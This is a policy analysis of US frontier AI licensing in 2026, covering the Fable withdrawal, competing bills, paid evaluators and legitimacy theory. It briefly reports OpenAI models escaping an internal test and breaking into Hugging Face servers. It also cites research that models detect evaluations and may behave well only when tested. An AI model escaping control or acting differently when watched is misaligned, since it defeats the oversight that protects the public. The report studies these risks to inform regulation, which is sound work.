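In October, Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* described the result as a licensing system in practice. Others had said the same by late June, including *What Should Be Done* (2026) from the Foundation for American Innovation, a right-leaning think tank. The description fits the two June cases, in which developers did not offer their models freely until the government agreed. It fits less well after August, because outsiders cannot tell which developers have used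 the framework or whether officials have asked any of them to wait.

### Security or retaliation

The government had real reasons to worry about security. Anthropic had itself warned about Mythos's capabilities. In July, after Commerce had lifted its controls, OpenAI models escaped from an internal test and broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Independent investigators found that about 700 AI agents had taken part. The incident supports the concern about models' hacking abilities, but a rule about releases would not have prevented it because OpenAI was still testing the models.

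Critics suspect that the government also wanted to punish Anthropic. Earlier in the year, the Pentagon had designated the company a supply-chain risk after it refused to let its technology be used for "any lawful purpose". Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth responded to the June directive by writing that every passing day proved the Pentagon had been right to throw Anthropic out. Rozenshtein noted that the government reportedly had no plans to restrict other models with similar abilities. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* includes the opinion that officials were not seriously alarmed and were using regulation to hurt a company they disliked.

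The GPT-5.6 launch weakens the claim that officials singled out Anthropic. Journalist Timothy Lee (2026), in *The US now has a de facto model licensing system*, treated the launch as answering whether the June controls were a special case or a new policy for the whole industry. OpenAI still received a request before its launch, whereas Anthropic received an order after its own. But by Sacks's account, Anthropic had also received a request and turned it down. Amazon, the reported source of the warning, also had little financial reason to exaggerate a flaw in Fable, because it is a major investor in Anthropic and sells it computing power.

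The sharpest criticism comes from advocates, who were already sceptical of this administration or of regulation in general. The Center for American Progress cites a long record of retaliation by Trump's officials and wants Congress to require disclosure and court review. But it concedes that the action against Anthropic may have been legitimate and that another administration might have done the same. The libertarian Cato Institute, where Londoño works, opposes approval systems for AI and warns that officials could use export controls or a supply-chain designation to punish any company they choose. Both groups object to the government's unchecked discretion, though they disagree about how much regulation AI needs. A contributor to Just Security made nearly the opposite complaint, that the June order created a sound basis for reviewing models but did not make the review binding.

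The available evidence doesn't establish whether the government acted for security reasons or in retaliation. To find out, an investigator would need to run the same tests on Fable and on a similar model from a company on good terms with the White House. If Anthropic is right that GPT-5.5 could find the same flaws, that comparison looks bad for the government, because GPT-5.5 stayed on the market. But the flaws found in the demonstration may not show how dangerous Fable would be without its safeguards. Publishing the test results would help the government as well as its critics, because the government cannot easily show now that it acted for the reasons it gave.

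### A test of bypass more than of technical mandates

These events cannot show whether a technical mandate would protect AI licensing from politics, because no agency had one. CAISI had a technical role but no authority over releases, and Commerce, which had that authority, published no technical criterion that a model had to meet. The June order gave the NSA the technical task of deciding which models were covered, but not the power to approve or refuse them.

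In 2026, experts tested models and political officials decided what to do about them. That division can work if officials have to wait for the experts' findings, publish them and explain any departure from them, but none of this was required. CAISI could not stop a release, so officials who wanted to restrict a model used other powers that could, much as presidents have used other statutes to raise tariffs without the ITC. Making CAISI fully independent would not have limited those powers.

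Speed is the best argument for keeping such powers. If a model could help thousands of people attack hospitals or power stations, a government could not wait months for hearings. Export controls took effect within hours, but this left Anthropic no chance to answer the evidence before it lost its customers, and a mistaken order would have done just as much damage. Several bills in Congress would create a clearer process for such decisions.

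### Why an election cycle would not be visible

All six decisions in the table came in the five months before the midterm elections of 3 November 2026. The Center for American Progress described a hypothetical case in which the administration gave the Republican National Committee early access to a new model and denied it to the Democrats. No evidence has emerged that this happened.

The timing alone is weak evidence of a political cycle. A cycle has to recur over several elections, and the government had made no comparable release decisions before 2026. Concern about Mythos prompted most of the six decisions, so they count as closer to one event than to six. The last five months before a federal election make up about a fifth of every two-year period, so a single unrelated event would fall within them about one time in five.

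Developers and technology also affected the timing. Anthropic released Fable in June, so the government could hardly have withdrawn it earlier. GPT-5.6 followed two weeks later because OpenAI had finished it. The 1 August date came from a 60-day deadline in an order that Trump had postponed after technology leaders objected. The postponement is evidence of lobbying but not of an electoral motive.

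It is also unclear which decisions would have won votes. Restricting a model might appeal to voters who fear AI, and restoring it might appeal to companies and investors. The government did both within three weeks. Since a desire to win votes could explain either choice equally well, the two decisions don't support the theory that this desire drove them.

The research on antidumping duties covered three decades, but its findings about elections are still uncertain. A similar study of AI would need records of many release decisions across several election periods, including the test results, the date each developer was ready and the reasons for any delay. The government has made that study harder by keeping the records secret. If it continues, researchers could miss even a strong political cycle in future release decisions.

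## Proposals for AI licensing bodies and the pressure each would face

Members of Congress and at least one AI developer have proposed legal processes to replace the improvised decisions of June 2026. Under most of these proposals, officials whom the president can dismiss would hold the power to stop a model or ask a court to stop it. The proposals differ more in what happens if officials do nothing, which matters a great deal because test results for frontier models are often too uncertain to show whether a model is safe.

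Congress had passed none of these proposals by early December 2026, and pending bills lapse when the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027. Democrats will then control both chambers while Trump remains president. The law firm Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) predicts bipartisan interest in frontier safety but warns that divided government makes the scope and timing of any law uncertain.

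### The main designs compared

The American AI Security Act, which Democrat Josh Gottheimer and Republican Mike Lawler introduced in the House on 10 November, would make the NSA review powerful models before release, MeriTalk reported. The FRONTIER Act, from Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan, would let the commerce secretary suspend a model in an emergency. Anthropic has circulated a draft bill that would let a judge do this, according to CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers*. Democrat Pramila Jayapal's National AI Charter framework would require AI companies to hold a public charter (Broadband Breakfast, *Rep. Pramila Jayapal Pitches Bank-Style Federal Charters for AI Companies*, 2026).

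| Question | American AI Security Act | FRONTIER Act | Anthropic's draft | National AI Charter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who decides? | The NSA, under Commerce Department rules | The commerce secretary | A federal judge, if Commerce asks | Congress charters the largest firms; federal officials approve high-risk systems |
| By what test? | Serious cyber, chemical, biological or radiological threats | Imminent risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage | Similar thresholds, for fewer kinds of risk | Safety shown in government test facilities |
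| By what deadline? | 30 days, plus up to 30 more | Provisional orders last up to 45 days, final orders 90 | None reported | None for releases; charters need reapproval every 10 years |
| What if officials do nothing? | The developer can release | The developer can release | The developer can release | The developer cannot release |
| Who can appeal? | Not reported | The developer, first to Commerce and later to a court | Not reported, but a court decides from the start | Not specified |
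| Who pays? | No fee reported | Developers, through registration fees and payments to auditors | Developers may pay their evaluators | Companies, through charter fees |
| Who can dismiss the decision-maker? | The president | The president | Congress, by impeaching the judge | Voters, for Congress; not specified for officials |

### Review with a time limit

Under the American AI Security Act, a developer would give the NSA its model and information about training, safety tests and release plans. The developer would generally have to carry out the NSA's recommendations before release. New Jersey 101.5's *NJ congressman wants AI safety checks before powerful models go public* reported that the NSA could extend its 30-day review only once. If the government missed its deadline, the developer could release the model.

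This rule prevents officials from blocking a product through delay, a common complaint about nuclear licensing. But it also lets them approve a model without anyone taking responsibility. An official under pressure to let a risky model through could finish the review late instead of falsifying a finding. A president or Congress could do the same for every model by leaving the NSA short of reviewers. Drug law, by contrast, keeps a product off the market unless regulators approve it.

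The NSA's director has little protection from the president. In April 2025 Trump dismissed the director, General Timothy Haugh, without a public explanation, and the far-right activist Laura Loomer said she had urged Trump to do it. The agency's intelligence work would also still conflict with its role as a tester.

The *Secure Artificial Intelligence Development Act of 2026* (2026), a U.S. Senate bill from Democrat Mark Warner, would require a similar handover to the NSA 21 days before release. The NSA could offer only voluntary security advice, so developers would have to submit to testing, but officials could not refuse a release. A developer that failed to give access could face fines of at least $100,000 a day.

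Warner's bill would create an AI Risk Board inside NIST with some formal independence. Members would serve terms of up to three years, renewable once, and the board would fill its own vacancies by majority vote. But five agencies would choose the government members, and the commerce secretary would choose the outside experts, some of whom would work for AI developers. The secretary could also force a new member off the board by barring them from seeing classified information. The board could not block a model, but it would decide how to identify dangerous capabilities, so pressure on it could change which models the law covers.

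### Emergency orders under the FRONTIER Act

The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) would let the commerce secretary suspend or restrict a model's development, release or internal use after finding an "imminent catastrophic risk". It would not require official approval for each model. The bill defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that the model will contribute to harm above the thresholds in the table, through weapons assistance, certain autonomous crimes or escape from control.

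The word "imminent" may limit the secretary less than it seems to. The bill defines an imminent catastrophic risk as "a present or impending catastrophic risk". A government lawyer could argue that the risk only has to exist now, even if the harm might be years away. A court might reject that reading, but a developer would have to wait for the ruling.

The secretary would begin with a provisional order, which requires only a preliminary determination and no technical assessment. The developer would get notice and a chance to fix the problem first, unless the secretary decided there was no time. The developer could then ask for a hearing, but Commerce would run it and the secretary would decide the result. No court could review the provisional order until the secretary issued a final one, except on constitutional claims. A secretary who wanted only a few weeks' delay could therefore let the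 order lapse and never defend its factual basis in court.

A final order has better safeguards. The secretary must set out the facts and reasons in writing, publish the order with any necessary redactions, and make a new finding every 90 days to renew it. The developer can challenge it in the federal district court in Washington, which can set aside an arbitrary order. Nobody outside the government has a comparable right to challenge the secretary's decision not to act against a dangerous model.

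Expert advice would not bind the commerce secretary. The bill creates an under secretary for AI security, whom the secretary appoints, consults and can overrule. Before issuing a final order, the secretary must apply any relevant testing methods he or she has published. But the bill does not clearly require the secretary to publish any, so a secretary who wanted more freedom could publish none.

The under secretary could also exempt more companies by raising the law's thresholds for computing power, revenue and spending, but only Congress could lower them. Developers keep finding ways to train capable models with less computing power, which is a technical reason to lower that threshold. By contrast, a bill from senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal, which would require testing by the Energy Department, would let the energy secretary propose a new definition but require Congress to approve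 it, according to Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*.

The FRONTIER Act goes further than most regulatory laws to prevent officials from bypassing it. No official, including the president, could use another law to restrict a model on the ground that it posed an imminent catastrophic risk, and a developer could sue to stop an official who tried. But the ban covers only restrictions made on that ground. Officials might still limit a model by citing foreign policy, unreliable suppliers or a smaller security risk, and the June letter to Anthropic shows how little they may say about their reasons.

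The bill grew out of a broader discussion draft, the Great American AI Act, which Obernolte and Trahan released in June. That draft also relied on private auditors under Commerce's supervision, according to ABA Banking Journal's *Proposed bill seeks to establish federal regulation of AI* (2026). FedScoop's *Bipartisan ‘Great American AI Act’ draft proposes new federal AI governance framework* reported that the draft would have written CAISI into law and authorised $100 million a year for it, ten times its current budget. The FRONTIER Act leaves CAISI out, so the secretary would be guaranteed less expertise.

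Trahan is reworking the bill and may advance it without Obernolte, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). The new version would override only state laws weaker than the federal one.

### Anthropic's draft and its interest in the outcome

Anthropic's draft would let the government block a model only if it posed a foreseeable, imminent risk from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control. The risk would have to exceed roughly the same thresholds as the FRONTIER Act's. Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026) explains that only the Commerce Department could act, and only by persuading a federal judge in Washington.

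The judge is the only decision-maker in these proposals with strong protection from the president. Federal judges serve for life unless Congress impeaches and removes them, and *Trump v. Slaughter* did not affect them. The main objection to using judges is that few of them understand AI, so they would depend on expert witnesses. Court hearings can also be slow, although judges can issue temporary orders within hours when they have to.

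Like judicial review of licences, requiring Commerce to go to court to block a developer would do little to stop officials from letting a developer proceed for political reasons. A president who wanted to help a developer would only need Commerce not to bring a case, and no judge would then review the decision.

Anthropic would benefit from this arrangement. In June, Commerce made it withdraw two models without going to court, which the draft as reported would have prevented. It would also be among the first companies the law regulated. The News International's *What Anthropic's draft AI bill would let Washington block?* notes both this conflict and the high thresholds. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI, a think tank, called the proposal "pretty reasonable" but weaker than the FRONTIER Act, CNA reported. Anthropic's competitors would get the same protection, so its interest does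 not make the idea wrong, but it is a reason to compare the draft with the company's public recommendations.

Anthropic (2026) had set out a wider range of options in its *Advanced AI Framework* in June. One would let an agency prohibit new releases if a developer skipped required tests, hired an unqualified evaluator or gave the evaluator too little access. These violations are much easier to prove than an imminent catastrophe. The framework also covers automated AI research, which the draft bill reportedly does not include among the risks that would justify blocking a model.

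The framework also suggests limiting political discretion by allowing the agency to act only on listed violations, including an evaluator's finding of significant risk, and not on its own assessment of the danger. This would make it harder for a minister to invent a risk, but it would also give the evaluator, whom the developer might be paying, great influence over whether the agency could act.

OpenAI published its own blueprint for a federal framework on 2 June, and *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (Khan, 2026) examines it provision by provision. Developers' advice is useful because they know more about their models than Congress does, but the stacked-deck theory predicts that they will try to write their preferences into the procedures.

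### Charters from Congress

Jayapal's framework, which is not yet a bill, would give elected politicians the most direct control. Congress would have to approve the charter of any AI company worth at least $1 billion, and a new authority would charter smaller companies. High-risk systems would need federal approval before release. Companies could not own both AI systems and the infrastructure that runs them, and their boards would have to include union and public-interest representatives.

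The proposal borrows from bank regulation, but modern American banks usually get their charters from regulators, not Congress. The history of congressional charters suggests that they offer little insulation from political pressure. Supporters of the Second Bank of the United States asked Congress to renew its charter in 1832, four years early, partly to force President Andrew Jackson to take a position before the election. Jackson vetoed the renewal, campaigned against the bank, and won reelection. The charter expired in 1836.

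A ten-year charter could repeat such fights every decade. Congressional elections take place every two years, so a company chartered in an election year would also seek reapproval in one. If Congress did not agree to renew the charter, the company might lose its right to operate, which would give a small group of legislators great bargaining power. Jayapal's supporters could reply that elected representatives should decide whether such powerful companies may exist, and that a public vote is easier to judge than a private phone call to a regulator.

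The authority for smaller companies would at least have its own income from charter fees, and a bipartisan council of state attorneys general would advise it. But the framework does not specify who could dismiss the authority's leaders, and after *Slaughter* the president probably could.

### Evaluators whom developers pay

The FRONTIER Act and Anthropic's draft both rely on private evaluators. Under the FRONTIER Act, the largest developers would each hire an independent verification organisation licensed by the under secretary. The organisation would report to the government and the developer at the same time, at least every six months, and refer any imminent catastrophic risk to the commerce secretary within 72 hours. Anthropic's draft would require evaluators to register with the Commerce Department and would set the same 72-hour limit.

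A developer that chooses and pays its evaluator has a reason to pick a lenient one. Anthropic's draft forbids payment that depends on the result, but an evaluator who reports bad results may still not be hired again. The FRONTIER Act requires conflict-of-interest rules and an annual report from Congress's auditors on whether the evaluators are independent of the industry.

There is good evidence that changing who chooses and pays auditors can reduce false reporting. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013) describes an experiment by Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues in the Indian state of Gujarat, where industrial plants normally hired their own pollution auditors. For a randomly chosen group of plants, the regulator assigned auditors at random, paid them from a central fund and had other inspectors recheck some of their readings. These auditors were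 80 per cent less likely to report falsely that a plant met the pollution limit, and the plants reduced their pollution.

Anthropic's framework similarly warns of "evaluator shopping" and suggests that the government rate evaluators, assign good ones at random in high-stakes cases and pay them from a common fund. Random assignment would be harder for AI than for pollution, because few organisations can test a frontier model properly. AI test results would also be harder to check. An inspector in Gujarat could measure the same chimney again, but two competent AI evaluators may disagree about what a result means.

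Government supervision of evaluators gives politicians a second way to apply pressure. The FRONTIER Act lets the under secretary revoke an evaluator's licence for several reasons, including that its methods have become obsolete. An administration could use that power to threaten an evaluator whose findings it disliked. The under secretary could also order extra assessments of a large developer at any time, which would be useful after a serious incident but would also make it easy to harass the company.

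The FRONTIER Act protects licensed evaluators from nearly all lawsuits over catastrophic harm, except for deaths and serious injuries caused by wilful misconduct. Few organisations may accept the work without this protection. But with little to fear from victims, an evaluator would depend mainly on developers for income and on the government for its licence, and both might want the same favourable report.

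Gottheimer argues that private testers lack the capacity and security clearances to replace government reviews, according to MeriTalk. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed in September that outside evaluators get desks, badges and laptops at AI companies, and Altman made a similar commitment for OpenAI, New Jersey 101.5 reported. Evaluators who work beside a developer's staff should notice more than occasional visitors do, but they may become reluctant to embarrass people they see every day.

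### The European and British bodies

The EU's AI Office does not license models before release. The AI Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training used more than 10<sup>25</sup> operations, and the developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of the model meeting that threshold or becoming certain to meet it. The office can demand documents and test the model. Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to fine developers of general-purpose models up to 3 per cent of their worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. It can also require a developer to restrict, withdraw or recall a model.

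These powers are stronger than any American tester's, but a model stays on the market unless the Commission acts. A panel of independent scientists can formally warn the office about a model, which makes a serious risk harder to ignore, but the Commission decides how to respond. Developers can challenge its decisions in the EU's courts.

The EU's AI Office is part of the European Commission, so pressure on European trade policy can become pressure on AI enforcement. In August 2025 Trump threatened tariffs on countries whose digital rules he considered unfair to American technology companies. A commissioner who feared such tariffs could delay a case against an American developer without changing any technical finding. No evidence has emerged that this has happened in an AI Act case, but outsiders would find it hard to detect because the office is inside the Commission.

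The British government set up its AI Security Institute in 2023 without legal power to demand a model or stop a release. The institute is part of the science ministry and gets access to models through agreements with developers. It makes no licensing decisions for developers to influence, but a developer that disliked its findings could refuse to provide its next model, and ministers can change what the institute studies. In February 2025 they changed "Safety" in its name to "Security" and said it would not focus on bias or freedom of speech.

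The institute's expertise and published tests give it some influence even though it lacks powers. That influence depends on ministers letting it publish and on developers continuing to cooperate.

### How well drug-style approval fits AI

Several American proposals resemble drug regulation. *An FDA for AI?* (2024), by Daniel Carpenter, the historian of the FDA, and Carson Ezell, examines drug regulation as a model for AI. It defines approval regulation as a system in which a company must run certain experiments and the government grants a licence based at least partly on the results. It concludes that simply copying this system would suit frontier AI poorly.

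One difficulty is defining the product. A pill sold in a pharmacy should be the same as the one tested in the trial, but a developer can change an AI model's safeguards or connect it to new tools after release, and customers can train it further. Someone has to decide which changes need a new review. The FRONTIER Act leaves the criteria for a "substantial modification" to the under secretary, who could make compliance easy or very difficult for a developer that updates its models every few weeks.

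Carpenter and Ezell also point out that nobody can assign reliable probabilities to many of the harms. Researchers can count a drug's side effects in a trial with thousands of volunteers, but they have no acceptable way to measure the risk of catastrophe by experiment. The harms may also spread to people who never used the model, and responsibility is divided among the developer, the cloud provider and the customer. Licensing only the developer would therefore miss some sources of harm.

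They leave open the possibility that approval could work, but suggest that governments first learn from other kinds of AI regulation and improve the tests. Waiting is risky because a government without a legal process may improvise one in a crisis, as the Trump administration did in June.

Mark and Scher (2025), in *Governing AI R&D*, are more optimistic about approval. They draw on drug, aircraft and nuclear licensing and argue that a similar system for AI could survive constitutional challenges if Congress clearly authorised it. Their main worry is that ordinary American rulemaking may be too slow to keep up with the technology. An agency that could rewrite its criteria quickly would solve this problem, but it would also make it easier for politicians to get the criteria changed quickly.

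### Which criteria could bind an official today

A technical criterion can bind an official only if other competent people would reach the same answer from the same evidence. The AI criteria that are easiest to check tend to reveal the least about danger. For example, a fixed testing period is easier to check than a test score but reveals less about whether a system is dangerous.

| Criterion | How well outsiders can check it | What it reveals about danger |
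|---|---|---|
| Computing power used in training | Fairly well, from company records | Little, since smaller models can be dangerous |
| Whether testers had full access for a set period | Very well | Nothing directly, but it makes other tests more reliable |
| Score on a fixed test | Well, if the method is fixed and the questions stay secret | Something, though a low score may reflect poor testing |
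| Expert time needed to defeat the safeguards | Roughly | A good deal about misuse |
| How much the model helps a novice make a weapon | Slowly, through experiments with people | A great deal |
| Whether the model behaves differently when nobody is testing it | Poorly | A great deal |

Even a well-run test can leave wide uncertainty. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, measures the length of software tasks that a model can complete half the time, based on how long they take a human expert. In November 2025 it estimated 4 hours 49 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes. If a law had restricted models that scored above eight hours, an official could have defended either restricting the model or allowing it.

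Many tests do not report their uncertainty. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean et al., 2025) reviewed 445 benchmarks for language models and found that only 16 per cent used statistical tests to compare results. Many also lacked clear definitions of the broad abilities, such as reasoning, that they were said to measure.

The choice of method can matter more than the precision of the result. In the *Virology Capabilities Test* (2025), OpenAI's o3 model answered about 44 per cent of difficult questions about laboratory work correctly, while expert virologists averaged 22 per cent on questions in their own specialities. That summer, the research organisation Active Site ran a trial with 153 novices in a real laboratory. Of those with AI models, 5.2 per cent completed the core tasks, compared with 6.6 per cent of those with only the internet, a difference that was not statistically significant. An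 official in 2025 could therefore have called AI dangerous or harmless in biology by choosing one of these methods, though newer models may well help more.

Models may also recognise when they are being tested. Needham and colleagues, in *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (2025), gave models 1,000 prompts and transcripts from tests and real use. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 0.83 at telling tests from real use, against 0.92 for people. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* warns that this ability has made pre-release safety testing harder. A model that behaves well because it recognises a test could earn a licence it should not have.

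Tests of safeguards are more promising. The British institute reported in December 2025 that its experts had needed about ten minutes to find a general way around one model's biological safeguards, and more than seven hours for a model released six months later. A law could require safeguards to withstand expert attack for a set number of hours. The result would still depend on the attackers' skill, and the institute found weaknesses in every system it tested.

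The most reliable result is a repeatable demonstration of danger. If a tester can show several times that a model breaks into a realistic network without help, other experts can repeat the test, and officials would struggle to dismiss the result. A failed attempt proves much less, because a better tester might succeed. A statute could therefore reasonably require officials to restrict a model after a specified demonstration, and to refuse a licence if the developer had not given testers enough time and access. It would not yet be reasonable to require officials to declare a model safe whenever it scored below a certain number.

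### A borderline model a month before an election

Suppose a law treats a model as too dangerous if it completes a standard simulated attack on a hospital network in more than 20 per cent of attempts. None of the proposals contains this test, but it can illustrate how each would handle the same evidence. A developer finishes testing on 7 October 2028, a month before the presidential election. The model succeeded in 9 of 50 attempts, or 18 per cent.

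With so few attempts, the true success rate could plausibly be anywhere from 10 to 31 per cent. Testers would need about 1,400 attempts to narrow that range to roughly 16 to 20 per cent. Even then, they would not know whether a more skilled tester could get the model to succeed more often.

The true rate could be 10 per cent or 31 per cent, so the developer cannot prove that it is below 20 per cent, and the government cannot prove that it is above. If everyone followed the rules and no politician intervened, the outcome would depend only on which of them had the burden of proof.

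Under the American AI Security Act, the first 30 days would end on 6 November, the day before the vote. A president who wanted to celebrate an American breakthrough could press the NSA to finish early with mild recommendations. One who feared a cyberattack during the campaign could press for the extension, which would move the deadline to 6 December. Because the result is so uncertain, either request would be easy to defend. The default favours release after a delay, since the developer could release the model in December if the NSA never reached a conclusion.

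The FRONTIER Act would let the developer release the model on 7 October if it had met its reporting and audit duties. A president who favoured the release would only need the commerce secretary to do nothing. A president who opposed it could press the secretary for a provisional order blocking it that day. Even if the developer asked for a hearing immediately, the secretary could wait until 6 November to decide, and the order could last another week. The model would then stay off the market until after the election, and no court would have considered the test results by then.

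Anthropic's draft would make that reversal harder, because Commerce would have to convince a judge that 9 successes in 50 simulated attacks showed an imminent risk of mass harm, and it probably couldn't. The same high standard would also make it hard to stop the model if officials were sincerely and rightly worried.

Under the National AI Charter framework, the developer would need federal approval as well as its charter. The framework sets no deadline for that approval, so officials could wait until after the election by asking for the other 1,350 attempts. Because the default leans against release, a president who wanted the model out before the vote would need someone to approve it openly despite the uncertain result, which might make officials more careful. But the developer would have a strong reason to please whoever controlled the approval, especially with its competitors' models already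 on sale.

An outsider who saw only the outcome could not tell whether pressure had caused it in any of these cases, because an honest official could justify releasing the model, delaying it or asking for more tests based on a score of 18 per cent with such a wide range.

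## What makes an expert body's licensing decisions legitimate

An official judging a borderline model needs to know how risky it is and how much risk the public should accept in return for its benefits. Experts are well qualified to estimate the risk, but they have no more right than anyone else to decide how much of it other people should bear. An expert licensing body is therefore easier to defend if elected politicians openly choose the acceptable level of risk and the experts judge whether a model exceeds it.

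### Measuring a risk and accepting it

Suppose testers estimate that releasing a model would raise the yearly chance of a cyberattack that kills 1,000 people from 1 in 1,000 to 3 in 1,000. That adds an average of two deaths a year. They also expect the model to save five lives a year by helping hospitals find faults in their systems. One official would approve the release because it would save more lives than it would take. A colleague who accepts every figure might still refuse, because 1,000 people could die at once and many of them would never have benefited from the model.

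More testing could raise the estimate from 3 in 1,000 to 6 in 1,000. The model would then be expected to cause as many deaths as it prevented, and the official who favoured release might reconsider. But no test could show that the colleague was wrong to fear one large disaster more than the same number of deaths in separate incidents.

Even the choice of unit for measuring risk involves a value judgement. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) cites a British nuclear standard under which a yearly risk of death to a member of the public is "broadly acceptable" below one in a million per plant and unacceptable above one in 10,000. A model that caused two extra deaths a year among about 340 million Americans would pass easily, because the risk to each person would be roughly 1 in 170 million. A limit on how often a disaster may kill 1,000 people could well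 exclude the same model.

In 1983 the US National Research Council, which advises the government on science, recommended that agencies distinguish assessing risks from deciding what to do about them. It also wanted agencies to publish written assessments before making decisions and have outside scientists review them, as the council's *Issues in Risk Assessment* (1993) recounts. The separation is never complete. Testers who see 9 successful attacks in 50 attempts must still choose whether to emphasize the middle or the top of the range of plausible success rates, and that choice depends partly on whether they think it is worse to overstate the risk or understate it.

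The Federal Aviation Administration sets the acceptable frequency of catastrophic accidents. According to *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026), AI developers mostly set their own limits, usually as levels of ability that trigger extra safeguards. Many also judge a new model by how much risk it adds to some baseline, such as a competitor's model. Anthropic made this kind of comparison when it defended Fable by pointing to GPT-5.5. Total risk can grow a lot this way without any single release looking reckless. If eight releases in a row each add 10 per cent to the risk of the one before, the risk more than doubles.

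### Public say, fair procedure and good results

A decision is legitimate if people have good reason to obey it even when they dislike it. Scharpf (1998), in *Interdependence and Democratic Legitimation*, finds two such reasons in Lincoln's phrase about government by the people and for the people. Decisions may come from what citizens want (the input side) or serve their common interest (the output side). Political scientists have since added a third reason, fair procedure, which they call "throughput". Schmidt and Wood (2019), in *Conceptualizing throughput legitimacy*, judge it by whether officials answer for their decisions, explain them openly and listen to a wide range of people.

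Scholars often assume that good results can make up for a lack of public input, and that public input can make up for poor results. Schmidt and Wood argue that good procedure cannot make up for a lack of either, though bad procedure can cast doubt on both. A licensing body that held exemplary hearings and then approved a disastrous system would get little credit for the hearings.

An AI licensing body can't easily earn legitimacy through results, because nobody can observe the disasters its refusals prevented. If ten years pass without a catastrophe, the body may have done its job well, or the refused models may have been harmless. Procedure therefore matters more here than in monetary policy, where everyone can see the inflation rate. Schmidt and Wood make a similar point about any policy whose results are unclear in the short term.

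Giving the public a say also leaves out some of the people affected, since a frontier model affects people in countries that have no vote on its release. Scharpf describes the same problem with German interest rates, which could cause unemployment in France even though French voters had no say in them. The June order that cut off foreign users of Anthropic's models had much larger effects of this kind, and neither an elected president nor an American expert panel would have had to answer to those users.

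### Tucker's conditions

Paul Tucker, a former deputy governor of the Bank of England, proposed seven conditions for giving power to officials insulated from both the government and the legislature. Tucker (2018), in *Unelected Power*, regards expertise as necessary but not sufficient to justify this insulation, because experts could publish advice and leave the decision to a politician. He thinks the commitment problem is a better reason, since politicians may be tempted to break promises such as keeping inflation low. A policy should meet all seven conditions, after wide public debate, before such officials are given power over it. Money and Banking's *Making Unelected Power Legitimate* reprints the conditions.

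| Condition | Does frontier AI licensing meet it? |
|---|---|
| Legislators can specify the goal | Yes for a narrow goal, such as preventing attacks that kill many people, but not for "safe AI" |
| Public preferences are fairly stable and concern a major social cost | The cost could be enormous, but preferences are still forming |
| Governments struggle to commit to a settled policy | Yes, on recent American evidence |
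| The tools should work, and outside experts can judge them | Partly, since outside experts exist but tests cannot yet show that a model is safe |
| The body will not make big choices about distribution or values, or shift political power | Not if it chooses the acceptable risk or decides who may use a powerful model |
| The legislature can oversee the body | Only if its members can see enough of the evidence |
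| Professional esteem can hold officials to the goal | Partly, since many of the peers whose esteem matters work for developers |

Recent US policy on AI illustrates the commitment problem. Within hours of returning to office in 2025, President Trump revoked an order by his predecessor that required developers to share safety test results with the government. Loesel (2026) points out in *Washington Doesn’t Need Beijing’s AI Playbook* that by May 2026 his administration was considering reviews of its own. A company deciding how much to spend on safety testing could not have relied on either policy lasting.

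A body with broad power over AI would still not meet Tucker's criteria, mainly because it would have to choose between values. A narrower body that applied a limit set by Congress would come much closer, though the tests would still be weak. Tucker also requires job security for the officials in charge, which a federal licensing body probably could not offer after *Trump v. Slaughter*. Its leaders would then answer to voters through the president, but anyone planning beyond the next election could rely less on their promises.

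### The case for leaving it to politicians

Voters can't remove a panel of scientists that mishandles AI, as they can a president. In The Regulatory Review's *Reining in Technocracy to Increase Democratic Legitimacy*, Tucker argues that elections let people turn against a failed government without turning against the whole system. People have no such outlet when unelected officials fail. This matters for AI because a wrongly granted licence could kill thousands. Sharing power can also make it harder to tell who is to blame. The U.S. Supreme Court majority in *Slaughter* quoted Alexander Hamilton's warning that a plural executive "tends to conceal faults and destroy responsibility".

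Calling a decision technical can hide a choice that officials ought to defend in public. A body that refuses to license a model, citing a lack of evidence, may have decided that avoiding a small chance of disaster matters more than faster medical research. A politician who made that choice openly would face questions about the patients who had to wait. Politicians can also weigh jobs, defence and relations with China together, while a body created to prevent catastrophes has reason to care mostly about those.

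The industry can still influence an expert body that is insulated from politicians, because the body would depend on developers for access, information and probably many of its staff. A president at least needs votes from millions of people who have no stake in an AI company.

Voters have little control over individual licences even when a president decides them. They choose a president on many issues at once, and a second-term president cannot run again. Voters also had too little information to judge the restrictions on Anthropic's models or the decision to lift them. Politicians, too, label their decisions technical, as Kathleen Sebelius did when she overruled the FDA on emergency contraception. Industry leaders can also influence politicians, as the postponement of Trump's AI order suggests.

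Another danger of political control is that the conditions for approval may grow. China first required companies to register their algorithms, and regulators later withheld approval until a model's ideology satisfied them. Loesel fears that an American rule about cyber weapons could similarly become a demand to "explain why your model disagrees with federal policy on X". Loesel uses this risk to argue against any mandatory review, but it is also a reason to define the grounds for refusal narrowly in law.

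These replies show that politicians share many of the experts' faults, but do not answer the objection that experts have no right to choose how much risk the public should run. Industry could also still capture the body, because better funding rules cannot quickly create more independent specialists. The objection about voters is weaker if Congress writes the goal and can change it. But a president who likes how the body is working could veto the change, so voters might need years to correct a mistake.

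### Limits set by the legislature

Congress could decide, for instance, that no licensed model may raise the yearly chance of an attack that kills 1,000 people by more than 1 in 1,000. The model in the earlier example adds 2 in 1,000, so the body would have to refuse it a licence. If Congress set the limit at 5 in 1,000, the model would qualify for a licence on the same test results, and voters would know that Congress was responsible.

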